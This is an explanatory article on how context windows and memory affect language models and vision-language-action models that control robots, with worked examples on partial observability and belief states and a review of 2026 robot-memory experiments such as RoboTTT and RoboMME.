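# Long context windows in language models that control physical systems

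## How does a language model control a machine, and what does its context hold?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, and now usually images, and produces text one small piece at a time. Engineers now connect such models to robots and other machines. In some setups the model sends commands directly to a robot arm. In others it writes the program that drives the arm, or monitors a second network that drives it. In every setup, the model produces each output from a finite amount of material supplied by other software, such as the instruction, camera images, sensor readings and a record of earlier commands, rather than from a continuous view of the machine. This material is the model's context, and the context window is the maximum amount of it that the model can take.

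Context windows held a few thousand units of text at the start of the 2020s, and many now hold about a million. A controller with a small window soon loses what happened earlier in the job, while one with a large window could have a record of the whole job so far available at every decision. Whether this makes machines more reliable depends on which part of the machine the model controls, how often it acts and what information it has when it acts.

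### Tokens, attention and weights

Language models read and write in tokens, which can be single characters, whole words or pieces of long words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens to about 60 to 80 English words, so a 400-word page of safety rules takes about 500 to 670 tokens. Images also become tokens, each representing a patch of the picture, and some robot models represent motions as tokens too, in the form of coded numbers.

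Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 whose central operation is attention. Attention is the means by which earlier tokens influence the next one. Each layer of the network turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of the newest token, q, with the key k of every token in the context so far, and gives each of those tokens a share:

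share of token j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) ÷ (the sum of exp(q·kᵢ/√d) over all tokens i so far)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the shares add up to one. The layer then adds up the values of all the tokens, each weighted by its share. After dozens of such layers the model outputs its next token, which joins the context, and the process starts again. An image from an hour ago is therefore as directly available as the newest one if it is still in the context, although the shares are divided among everything else there too.

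Apart from the context, the model has only its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, describes the window as a "working memory", distinct from the data the model learned from. The weights can hold general knowledge, such as that glass breaks and mugs have handles, but not the fact that this particular robot put a glass on the lower shelf at ten past nine, because that happened after training ended and ordinary use does not change the weights. Once the event drops out of the context, the model has no record of it and can either look again or guess.

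Everything in a request takes up room in the context window: the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools the model may use, every earlier message and image, and the model's own output, including any reasoning it writes before it answers. In a conversation, the context grows with each turn. When the model controls a machine, each turn is a round of observing and acting, run by software called the harness. The harness takes the pictures, passes on the sensor readings, converts the model's output into commands, and selects which earlier material stays in the context.

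In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models controlled toy physics problems, legged robots and a robot arm. When the models used vision, the harness sent one camera frame per turn and kept the earlier frames in the context. The model therefore received no picture of anything that started and finished between two frames, however large its context window.

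### The layers of control

A robot runs several control loops at once, at very different speeds. At the lowest level, motor controllers compare each joint's position with its target and correct the difference, typically from several hundred to a thousand or more times a second. These loops don't use language and can't tolerate delays. The system that sets the motors' targets can run more slowly, but it still has to be fast. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control of the legged robots in their tests would require roughly 83 decisions a second.

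A policy sits above the motor loops. It is a rule or a trained network that turns observations into actions. In much of current robotics, the policy is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers make a VLA by further training a vision-language model, which already handles images and text, to output robot motions. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, shows how a VLA and the motor loops work together. The VLA produces a reference trajectory, the series of positions the body should pass through. A tracking controller then uses live feedback from the body to adjust that trajectory to the robot's actual dynamics, and drives the joints.

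Google's RT-2, from 2023, was the first model to be called a VLA. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google sent RT-2 one camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. RT-2 answered with eight numbers, including three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, and RT-2 then got the same question with a new image. Moving one can might take dozens of these rounds. Many later VLAs save time by predicting a short sequence of motions, called an action chunk, all at once.

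The top layer decides what the policy should do. Before RT-2, Google used a larger model in a data center to write short English commands and a smaller model on the robot to turn them into movement. Many systems have kept or revived that split. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes a range of them with one scheme. A slow vision-language model turns the overall task and its observations into a short instruction. A fast VLA converts that instruction and its own observation into motor actions, and keeps using the instruction until the slow model issues another. A memory module selects the past observations that the slow model receives.

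A model's speed varies a lot with its size. *Leap-VLA* (2026) cites Helix, a robot controller in which a vision-language model with 7 billion weights runs 7 to 9 times a second and a policy with 80 million weights runs 200 times a second. Large general-purpose models are much slower. Without extended reasoning, those that Berman and colleagues tested made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

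Language models are used at two levels of a machine's control system. At the top, general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT plan and supervise, with very large context windows and a few seconds between decisions. In the middle, vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are developed from language models for a narrower job, run much faster and usually have far less of the past in their context. A finding about long context at one level may not hold at the other.

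### Four ways to connect a model to a machine

A general-purpose model can do more than plan. Berman and colleagues distinguish four interfaces, and the context serves a different purpose in each.

In direct control, the model chooses the low-level action at every step. For a leg, the action is a set of torques or forces. In tests with an arm, it was a seven-number motion of the gripper. Every observation and action passes through the context, which fills up quickly but also holds the fullest record of the run.

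In programmatic control, the model writes a Python function that takes in sensor readings and returns actions. This controller then runs on its own at whatever speed the machine needs. The model's context has no influence on the machine while the controller runs. It matters between attempts, when the model reads how the last one went and rewrites the code.

With policy control, the language model sends commands to a separately trained policy. For a four-legged robot, the commands were forward, sideways and turning speeds, which a walking policy converted into steps. For the arm, a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed each motion, and the language model accepted, edited or replaced it.

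In the remaining interface, reinforcement learning supervision, the language model sets up a training run in which a new policy learns by trial and error. The model writes the scoring rule, designs the network and picks the training schedule, then deploys the trained policy. Like the Python controller, the policy runs without the language model.

The choice of interface affects performance about as much as the choice of model. When the models moved the arm directly, the best completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks and several completed none. Every model did far better when it supervised a VLA, but on those same tasks each still did worse than the VLA working alone. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. For direct and programmatic control of the toy problems and legged robots, the researchers paused the simulation while the model produced its answer. Because real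 machines can't be paused this way, those results show what a model could do if it were fast enough.

Direct control and policy control are the interesting cases for judging the value of a long context, because only in these can the model's record of the past change what the machine does while it is moving.

### Three rounds in a kitchen

Suppose a household robot has the usual parts, a general-purpose model that plans and a VLA that moves its arm. Its owner tells it to clear the table into the sink.

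In the first round, the harness sends the model the instruction, a page of safety rules, a list of the commands it may give, one image from the robot's camera and the current joint readings. The image shows a mug and a plate on the table and, across the room, a glass jug at the right edge of the sink. The model commands the VLA to put the mug in the sink and adds a note about the jug.

The VLA carries this out over several seconds. The harness then takes a new image, in which only the plate is left on the table, and the model commands the VLA to put the plate in the sink. This time the gripper slips. At the start of the third round, the newest image shows the plate still on the table, and the gripper reading shows that the gripper closed on nothing.

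| In the planner's context | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, safety rules, list of commands | Present | Same | Same |
| Camera images | Mug and plate on table, jug by sink | Round 1 image, plus one with only the plate on the table | Both earlier images, plus one with the plate still there |
| Joint and gripper readings | Arm folded, gripper empty | Round 1 readings, plus arm at sink, gripper empty | All earlier readings, plus arm at table, gripper closed on nothing |
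| Past commands | None | Mug to sink | Mug to sink, plate to sink |
| Model's own notes | None | Jug at right edge of sink | Same |

The plate on the table looks untouched in the third image alone, but the earlier command and the gripper reading, taken together with the image, show that a grasp failed. The model can then order a different grasp, such as one by the near edge of the plate. It can also use the note and the first image to locate the jug, which the camera no longer shows.

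By contrast, a VLA of the common kind receives only the current image, the current joint readings and the planner's latest command at each step. The failed grasp is not in that input, so it can influence the arm only through the wording of the next command. A planner with a complete record can therefore still be working through a policy that retains nothing from earlier steps. The harness could also have given the planner less history, by keeping only the newest image or replacing the older rounds with a short summary.

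### Window sizes in late 2026

Leading general-purpose models now usually have a context window of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, divided into at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens for input, reasoning and output together, according to Yang's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*.

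Some smaller developers offer much longer windows. On December 2, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a window of 4 million tokens. Savant uses sparse attention, which computes shares for only some of the earlier tokens and so avoids much of the computation that very long inputs otherwise require. Mirendil (2026), a startup that builds AI research agents, states that its Fern model holds up to 10 million tokens.

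These figures are the most a model accepts, and it may not use an input of that size well. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. A request can also reach other limits before it reaches the token limit. Anthropic's million-token models accept at most 600 images per request, which matters more for controlling a robot than for text-only work. Berman and colleagues had to avoid one provider of OpenAI's models because it silently capped requests at 50 images. A developer using Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robot planning, complained on Google's forum, in *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, that the service rejected anything over 131,072 tokens although the documentation listed a limit of 1,048,576. That is one user's experience with a preview version, but anyone building a controller would want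 to check the limit the service enforces.

Most robot policies use almost none of this capacity. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that most VLAs take in camera images, an instruction and, for arms and hands, joint readings "at the current time step only". *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports that most general-purpose VLAs use a single image or a window of less than a second. *ActMem* (2026) notes that this is true even when the underlying vision-language model can process video.

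*Vision-Language-Action Models* gives two reasons for keeping a policy's history short. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that have nothing to do with why an action was right. The size of the context window is not the reason. The model underlying *SimpleMemVLA* has a window of 262,000 tokens, and a minute of the robot's visual history takes up 5,600 of them, so roughly 45 minutes would fit.

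## Why would a machine need to remember?

A policy that receives only the current image can complete many tasks. To put a visible mug into a visible sink, it needs the positions of the mug, the sink and the gripper, and every new image supplies them. If the mug slips and lands on the table, the next image shows it there and the policy can try again. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that policies without memory already succeed at high rates on most earlier robot manipulation benchmarks, because the scene shows what remains to be done. The paper introduced a benchmark of 16 tasks that do require memory.

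In decision theory, the state of the world means every fact that affects what happens next. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), still the usual reference, says the Markov property holds if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action taken, so adding earlier states changes none of the probabilities. A robot's task is Markov if the current observation reveals everything about the state that matters for choosing an action. Otherwise, the task is partially observable.

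Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces partial observability to two causes. Sensors are noisy, so one state can produce different readings. They also have limited reach, so different states can produce the same reading even when they call for different actions, a problem known as perceptual aliasing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ActMem-VLA*, tested this problem with a robot arm that had to pick up a mango, weigh it and put it in a basket. The arm holds the mango just above the scale both before and after weighing it, and the two moments look nearly identical. A policy without memory succeeded in 2 of 20 trials. With a compressed record of the arm's past motions, but no past images, it succeeded in 13.

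A toy problem in Spaan's chapter shows why a record of past actions can be enough. A machine has two buttons and two positions that its sensor can't tell apart. One button works in the first position and the other works in the second. Pressing the working button moves the machine to the other position and earns a point, while pressing the wrong one leaves it in place and loses a point. A policy that always presses the same button earns at most one point and then loses one at every step. Pressing at random averages zero. A policy that records its last press can alternate buttons, and loses a point at most once, on the first press.

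### Two scoops

Suppose a robot must add exactly two scoops of beans to a tray that already holds plenty, so that the scene looks the same before the first scoop, after the first and after the second. A policy without memory can't distinguish these three moments and has to behave the same way at each. Let it add a scoop with probability p and stop otherwise. To succeed, it must scoop, scoop again and then stop:

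probability of success = p × p × (1 − p) = p²(1 − p)

This expression has slope 2p − 3p², which is zero at p = 2/3, where the probability of success reaches its maximum of 4/27, or about 15%. Training cannot raise this limit. A policy that perfectly imitated demonstrations of the task would arrive at p = 2/3, since the demonstrator scoops at two of the three identical moments. A policy that always makes the same choice always fails, because it either never starts or never stops.

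A two-bit counter that holds 0, 1 or 2 removes the problem. The robot adds a scoop of beans while the counter is below two, then stops. If every scoop works, the robot succeeds every time.

In *ECoMEM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment on a real robot arm. They compared π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model (VLA) without memory, with the same model plus a small set of explicit records, including a count of completed scoops. If a model without memory scoops again with probability p at each decision, it completes exactly n scoops and then stops with probability pⁿ(1 − p), which is highest when p = n/(n + 1).

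| Scoops requested | Theoretical limit without memory | π0.5 without memory | π0.5 with explicit records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4 of 12 | 16 of 20 |
| 2 | 15% | 0 of 12 | 19 of 23 |
| 3 | 11% | 0 of 11 | 11 of 12 |

The match with the theory is loose, because a dozen trials can't distinguish zero from 15% and a real scene changes a little with each scoop, but the gap between the last two columns is not in doubt. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on another robot. On two tasks that required a set number of repetitions, memory raised the success rate from 20% to 80% and from 6.7% to 93.3%.

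These tasks are hard because the machine has to stop. Zhao and colleagues found that a policy without memory scored nearly 100% on some tasks in an older simulated benchmark. They explain that a policy can meet that benchmark's success condition by repeating the same cycle of motions. A high score on a memory test is therefore weak evidence of memory unless the test penalizes going on too long.

### Belief states

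One remedy for partial observability is to store every observation and action since the start. Spaan's objection is that this record grows without limit. Decision theory offers a replacement of fixed size, the belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. Write b(s) for the current probability of state s. After the robot takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

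b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × (the sum of T(s′ | s, a) × b(s) over all states s) ÷ N

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, and O then shifts probability toward states that fit the new observation.

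Kaelbling and colleagues use a row of four cells to illustrate how a robot can update its estimate of where it is. The goal is the third cell, and the other three look identical. The robot starts in one of those three, each with probability 1/3. A command to move east works nine times in ten and otherwise moves the robot west, but the robot stays where it is if the move would take it past the end of the row. If the robot doesn't see the goal after one command to go east, the probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second command with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The two observations are identical, but together with the commands they make cell 4 by far the most likely.

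A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history. Once the robot has it, past actions and observations add no information about the current state, so the robot could delete its whole history without reducing the reward it can expect to earn. It does need the probability of each state, not just the most likely state. If it assigns a probability of 0.74 to one cell, looking for a landmark may be better than acting as if the location were certain.

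A full history can't recover what the robot never observed. In the scoop example, suppose one scoop in ten comes up empty and the camera can't see into the scoop. After two attempts, the belief state gives a probability of 0.81 that the robot has added two scoops, 0.18 that it has added one and 0.01 that it has added none. A complete video of the run would not change these probabilities, since no frame shows whether a scoop was empty. Only a better observation at the time would help. In Liu and colleagues' system, the count advances only when the lifted scoop visibly carries beans, so an empty scoop leads to another attempt.

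The theorem requires T and O to be correct, and the method lists every possible state separately, which Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Ten objects that could each be in any of 20 places have about 10 trillion arrangements, so nobody computes an exact belief state for a kitchen. The result still matters for the design of controllers because it shows that all they need from the past is an estimate of the current state, which can be far smaller than the record it came from.

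### What there is to remember

How much smaller depends on the task. A controller may need to recall information of widely different ages, and the age of the information has little to do with its size.

| Event | Age | What the controller needs from it | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hides an object | A second | The object's position | 16 bits for a point in a 256 × 256 image |
| A grasp fails | Seconds | Where and at what angle the gripper closed | A few numbers or a few images |
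| The robot finishes steps of a recipe | Minutes | Which steps are done | One bit per step |
| The owner states a rule in the morning | Hours | The rule | One sentence, about 20 tokens |
| A machine's parts wear down | Months | Hours of use, latest inspection result | A few numbers |

Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *MEM*, a memory system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A robot may need a few images from the last moments to keep track of a hidden object, while knowing which ingredients are already in the dish takes long-term memory but "only a few bits of information". They add that a verbal summary alone would lose the exact grasp angle and height that the robot needs to correct a slipped grasp. Fine detail thus matters most for recent events, which a short window can hold.

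For most household chores, a robot needs to remember only a few facts. The test tasks in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) include fetching a granola bar from a spot now out of view, returning a bowl to the plate it came from, counting packets into a drawer that hides them and heating a stove for a set time. These require the robot to remember a location, a pairing, a number and a start time, respectively. Some of Dai and colleagues' tasks require more memory because the robot must repeat a movement from a video, such as a winding route around a row of sticks.

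Wear is the oldest item in the table and the clearest case against storing everything. Spaan lists machine maintenance among the classic partially observable problems. The operator has to stop the machine to inspect it, inspections can miss flaws, and a good policy weighs the likely deterioration against the cost of stopping. Such a policy needs a running estimate of wear, which a few numbers can hold. Remembering the morning's rule doesn't require storing everything either. The rule is one sentence, while eight hours of visual history at *SimpleMemVLA*'s 5,600 tokens a minute come to about 2.7 million tokens.

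So the need for memory, which is real, is not yet a need for a long context window.

### Keeping everything or keeping an estimate

The best argument for keeping the raw history is that nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. A compact memory has to settle what to keep when an event happens, a problem that *SimpleMemVLA* calls write-time commitment. A system that stores only selected frames may miss the important detail, a compressor may blur it, and a running summary may overwrite it. With the raw history in context, the model can search for the detail when a decision requires it.

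Compressing a robot's memory can remove details it later needs. Torne and colleagues give an example of good compression in which their system shortens a note about putting a light green, a dark blue and a bright yellow bowl in the top right cabinet to a note about three bowls in that cabinet. The shorter note omits the colors, which the robot would need if the owner asked where the yellow bowl went. In a test from *MemER* (2025), a robot has to find three objects, and it learns what the next one is only after it has attempted to retrieve the last. An object it passed during the first search may be the target of the second. In *Memory Without Curation*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that dusts a table and must recall where each object stood and which way it was sweeping. They argue that tasks differ too much for anyone to specify in advance what a robot should remember.

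But they call a full history neither scalable nor necessary for control, and instead train a network to compress past images, actions and joint readings into a fixed number of tokens. Keeping a raw history also requires choosing early what to keep. *SimpleMemVLA* sets the length of the history and its frame rate separately for each group of tests, and keeps past frames only from the head camera, so anything outside those limits is lost.

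Others reply that a well-chosen estimate is smaller than the raw history and that people can check it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* that the fact a robot needs may not be in any single past frame. For example, no single frame shows that the robot is repeating an action for the third time. A model with the raw history has to count the repetitions again at every decision, whereas a counter already holds the number, and an engineer can check it.

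In *ReflexMem*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) built a memory of this kind, a short readable record of counts, locations and completed steps. The system records one of the robot's own steps only after camera images or joint readings confirm it. In one test, a robot had to scoop beans as many times as a green lamp had blinked. It succeeded in all 30 trials, while the best of four alternatives succeeded in half. In simulation on Dai and colleagues' benchmark, the system completed 647 of 800 runs with these checks, but only 376 when it instead marked each step as done after the time that step usually takes.

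Each of the two designs had the higher success rate in one comparison, so these results don't show which is better. On the 11 of Dai and colleagues' tasks where a learned policy controls nearly all the movement, Zhong and colleagues' record reached 93.3% and *SimpleMemVLA*'s raw video reached 90.2%. On a second benchmark, the raw video reached 91.6% and the record 88.0%.

The disagreement is about how much anyone knows about the job beforehand. Zhong and colleagues' system needs a separate setup for each task, in which a coding agent uses the instruction and some example runs to choose what to track. That suits a robot that scoops beans all day. But if the owner of a household robot later asks where the spare key went, the robot can answer from this kind of record only if the setup included keys.

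## Do robots trained on longer histories perform better?

*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. The researchers added a memory to an existing vision-language-action model (VLA) that uses only the current observation. They trained versions of the new model, RoboTTT, on histories from four seconds to more than four minutes long, then had real robot arms assemble toys. Scores rose with the length of the training history, up to the longest they tried.

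RoboTTT compresses images and tokens into this memory as they arrive and keeps no originals to read again. The memory is therefore not a context window, and it has the same risks as any compact memory.

### A memory made of weights

RoboTTT uses a technique called test-time training. It has a smaller set of weights alongside its ordinary ones, called fast weights, that keeps changing while the robot works.

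A test-time training layer turns each incoming token into a query, a key and a value, as attention does. Attention would store every key and value. This layer instead trains a small inner network f, whose weights are the fast weights W, to output the value when it receives the key:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η × (gradient of ‖f(Kₜ; Wₜ₋₁) − Vₜ‖² with respect to W)

Kₜ and Vₜ are the key and value at timestep t, and η sets the size of the correction. The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it makes the error smaller. To read the memory, the layer passes the query through the network it has just updated:

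Oₜ = f(Qₜ; Wₜ)

Suppose the inner network were a single weight that multiplies its input, starting at 0, with η = 0.25. If the key 1 arrives three times with the value 0.8, the weight moves to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7, halving the remaining error each time. Repetition strengthens the stored association without using more memory, which suits robot video, where most frames resemble the one before. But new information can also erase old information. If the same key then arrives with the value 0.2, the weight drops to 0.45.

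RoboTTT has a two-layer inner network in each of the 16 layers of the part that generates motions. At each timestep, these networks receive 16 tokens of visual information rather than whole images, along with tokens for the joint readings and the actions. The 8,000th timestep takes the same amount of computation as the first, whereas a transformer that attends to its full history slows down as the history grows.

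Training runs in two nested loops. The inner loop is the update described above. The outer loop is ordinary imitation learning, which compares the policy's motions with demonstrated ones and adjusts everything else, including the starting fast weights and the rules that produce keys, values and queries. The outer loop thus teaches the policy what is worth storing.

Running the outer loop over 8,000 timesteps at once would require the computer to hold intermediate results for all of them, so Jiang and colleagues cut each sequence into segments. The fast weights pass from one segment to the next, but the outer loop's corrections stop at the boundary, so the graphics memory needed depends only on segment length. Stopping the corrections there also means that training can't directly reward the policy for storing something in one segment that is useful only in a later one.

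The policy generates motions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, and it is trained on demonstrated motions with noise added. When every action chunk in a sequence had the same amount of noise, training was unstable and the robot made no meaningful progress. Giving each chunk its own random amount of noise solved both problems.

### Three toys

The base model was NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and the robot was a pair of arms at a table with four cameras. In the first task, the arms screw a roof onto a toy car, flip the car over and attach a wheel, which takes about two minutes. In the second, they spend about a minute placing two or three electrical components on a board in the right order. The team trained on 20 arrangements of the circuit and tested on 60 others. In the third task, which has ten stages and takes five minutes, the arms fit gears and wheels to both sides of a toy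 robot, attach its head and drive it with a remote control.

RoboTTT was compared with three other policies: GR00T alone, GR00T with one past frame, and a version that replaced the test-time training layers with another compact memory, Gated DeltaNet (GDN). GDN also has a fixed size but updates with a simpler, linear rule. Every policy started from the same recorded object positions.

| Runs completed in full | Toy car | Circuit | Toy robot |
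|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTTT | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| GDN | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T with one past frame | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T alone | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

RoboTTT had an average completion score of 79%, compared with 56% for GDN and 42% for GR00T alone. These scores include partial credit, so a car with its roof screwed down earns 45% even if the wheel is never attached. RoboTTT finished 24 of its 50 runs, and GDN finished 11.

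The difference between 24 and 11 is too large to be due to chance. The result on the longest task is less certain. Only two of the 40 runs succeeded, both with RoboTTT, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time if all four policies were equally good.

What the robot did differently fits the account of partial observability given earlier. Several stages of an assembly look alike, and the policies with less memory sometimes skipped a stage or made the motion for the wrong one. When the drill missed the roof screw, RoboTTT raised the arm, lined it up again and retried. The others went on to the next stage as if the screw were tight. (The single past frame made GR00T worse on the toy car, a problem for the next section.)

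### From four seconds to four minutes

For the question of length, the more important experiment is the one in which Jiang and colleagues varied the history used in pretraining, the general training that comes before a policy practices a specific task. The shortest was 128 timesteps and the longest 8,000, at 30 timesteps a second. The average score was 43.9% at 1,000 timesteps and 71.5% at 8,000, with no sign of leveling off. The team puts this gain at 62% in its abstract and 63% in its introduction. The scores give 62.9%, so 63% is the correct figure. (The 79% in the main comparison is higher because it came after extra training on the toy car.)

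When trained on sequences of 1,000 timesteps, about half a minute, RoboTTT did no better than GR00T with one past frame, which scored 45.6%. It outperformed that simple policy only when trained on longer sequences.

Every version of RoboTTT carries its fast weights through the whole run, but the versions were pretrained on sequences of different lengths. Jiang and colleagues explain the weaker results by noting that half a minute is shorter than any of the three tasks, so in a real run the fast weights kept changing for far longer than in training. The later task-specific training used 1,000-timestep sequences for all versions. The curve is therefore good evidence that a memory should be trained over the length of time for which it will work, but weaker evidence that the robot used facts from four minutes earlier. Resetting the fast weights partway through a run would help to separate the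 two explanations.

Longer sequences also contain more robot experience. Each version trained for 30,000 steps, with 64 sequences per step for lengths up to 4,000 timesteps and 16 for longer ones. At full length, the 8,000-timestep version processed about twice as many timesteps per training step as the 1,000-timestep version.

Extra data can't fully explain the improvement, though, because GDN was trained over the same range of history lengths and showed no upward trend. This also shows that longer training histories don't improve every kind of memory. Jiang and colleagues suspect that GDN's linear rule is too weak to find structure in thousands of nearly identical frames. Their suspicion is supported by a test in which they replaced RoboTTT's inner network with a linear one, and its score on the toy car fell by 27%.

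### Disturbances and mistakes

A robot that remembers what it has done should notice when someone undoes part of its work. To test this, a person pulled the roof or the wheel off the toy car after the robot had attached it. The training data for all the policies included half an hour of such disturbances. RoboTTT reattached the part in 33 of 40 trials (83%), GDN in 31, and GR00T alone in 21 (53%). Memory evidently helps here, but the test gives no reason to prefer RoboTTT's kind of memory or to think that the memory must be trained on very long sequences.

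Jiang and colleagues also used the robot's own mistakes as history. In DAgger, a standard way to improve a policy, the robot runs the policy, a person takes over when it goes wrong, and the person's corrections become training data. The mistakes are usually left out of training because the robot shouldn't imitate them. The team fed them into the fast weights as context and trained the policy to copy only the corrections, so that it would learn which correction follows which failure.

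Training on both the mistakes and the corrections in the same 100 recorded toy car runs raised RoboTTT's score by 36% and GDN's by 29%, relative to their starting scores. Training on the corrections alone raised the two scores by an average of 13%. GR00T alone scored 57% whether or not its training included the mistakes. Most of the gain came from recoveries after a wrong action, so this is some of the best evidence that a record of failure helps a policy that can read it. However, the useful part of the record may be quite recent, because a missed screw matters for the next few seconds.

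### A minute of uncompressed video

RoboMME, the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, lets researchers compare different kinds of memory on the same tasks. In simulation, a single arm at a table has to count, track hidden objects, identify an object from an earlier cue or copy a demonstrated motion. The team added 14 versions of memory to π0.5, the VLA from the scoop experiments, and limited each neural memory to 512 tokens, the same number that the current images take up. *SimpleMemVLA*, by contrast, later gave the model up to a minute of video on the same benchmark.

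| Source | What the policy has of the past | Success on RoboMME |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Nothing | 17.9% |
| | Compressed memory, by test-time training | About 22% |
| | Its own list of earlier sub-goals, in text | 32.7% |
| | 512 tokens from evenly spaced past frames | 44.5% |
| *SimpleMemVLA* | A 16-token state, updated as it goes | 20.6% |
| | The history compressed into 64 tokens | 22.6% |
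| | Eight past frames, without order or times | 31.5% |
| | Up to 60 seconds of video, with times | 88.3% |
| Dai and colleagues | People watching the video | 90.5% |

The people had an easier task than the robots because they only picked the next step from a list and a perfect planner moved the arm.

Test-time training, the method behind RoboTTT's gains, added only about four points in Dai and colleagues' study. They think that adding a few shallow memory layers to a finished model made training unstable, and that such memories need deeper integration and their own pretraining. RoboTTT had both, which would explain the different results, but the two projects used different tasks and base models, so this is a guess.

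The success rate of Dai and colleagues' best design rose steadily as they raised its memory limit from 64 to 512 tokens. On a real robot arm, it completed 25 of 40 trials across four tasks, compared with 4 of 40 for π0.5 without memory. No design was best at every task. Designs that used text sub-goals did well on several counting tasks, while those that used past frames were better at copying a path or pressing a button at the right moment.

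In *SimpleMemVLA*, the version that reached 88.3% uses a vision-language model that receives up to 120 past frames, in groups labeled by time, and writes one sentence naming the current step of the task. The network that generates the motions receives the model's internal state for that sentence and the current joint readings, but not the video. The three weaker versions in the table share the same base model, training data and sentence labels, and differ only in the form of the history.

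Still, the three keep very little of that minute of video, so the comparison is weak evidence about how good a compact memory can be. On the same benchmark, Zhong and colleagues' readable record came within eight points of the raw video while storing far less. It is safe to conclude only that a minute of ordered video works better than a handful of frames or a few dozen tokens.

Some smaller experiments in the same work are more informative about length. In one task, the robot must recall where it covered a colored block about 25 seconds earlier. It succeeds with a 30-second window and fails with a 15-second window. In a second task, the robot must press a button a set number of times, and success falls gradually as a shorter window cuts off more of the earlier presses. Shuffling the frames ruins performance on both tasks. The length of the history matters here because the window has to reach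 back to the relevant events, but neither task gives any reason to extend it beyond that.

Editing the video confirmed that the policy used it. When the experimenters hid one completed pick-and-place from a recording, the robot counted one fewer and did an extra one. When they replaced a magenta cue with a red one from another run, it reached for the red block. Hiding an irrelevant stretch of video did not change its behavior.

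Reading the extra video did not visibly hurt performance on LIBERO, a standard benchmark that needs little memory, where the policy's average of 97.5% equaled the best earlier result. On another memory benchmark, RoboMemArena, the policy completed 63.6% of runs, compared with 46.2% for Dai and colleagues' best design, but on the tasks that involve transferring objects it completed only 36%, compared with 64% for that design. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 35 of 60 trials of covering blocks and 28 of 40 trials of putting a block back where it came from. No other policy attempted those two tasks in the same tests, so the results show that the method works outside simulation but not how much the video contributed.

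*ActMem* kept the video history and also gave the motion network a direct view of the current wrist-camera image, which raised the result on RoboMemArena to 71.1%. The policy without this direct view also read a long history, so the improvement came from how the network used its inputs rather than from a longer history. On four real tasks, with 40 trials each, *ActMem* succeeded 68.8% of the time, ten points more than the best competing policy with memory.

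### One demonstration in the context

The context can also hold a demonstration of the task, which may matter more to a robot's owner than a record of the robot's past. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) argues this using the example of putting away groceries. A demonstration shows where the milk goes and which way the labels should face, details that an instruction to put the groceries away leaves out.

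*In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a policy that took on new tasks without retraining after it received the images, joint states and actions recorded while a person steered a robot arm through them.

Jiang and colleagues also used video of human hands. A person assembled a circuit while the robot watched, someone reset the parts, and the robot had to build the same circuit. The instruction was always "assemble circuit," so the robot could tell which circuit to build only from the video. RoboTTT succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and GDN in none. The test circuits were new only in how familiar parts were arranged, and during training the team had paired videos of people building circuits with robot runs that built the same ones.

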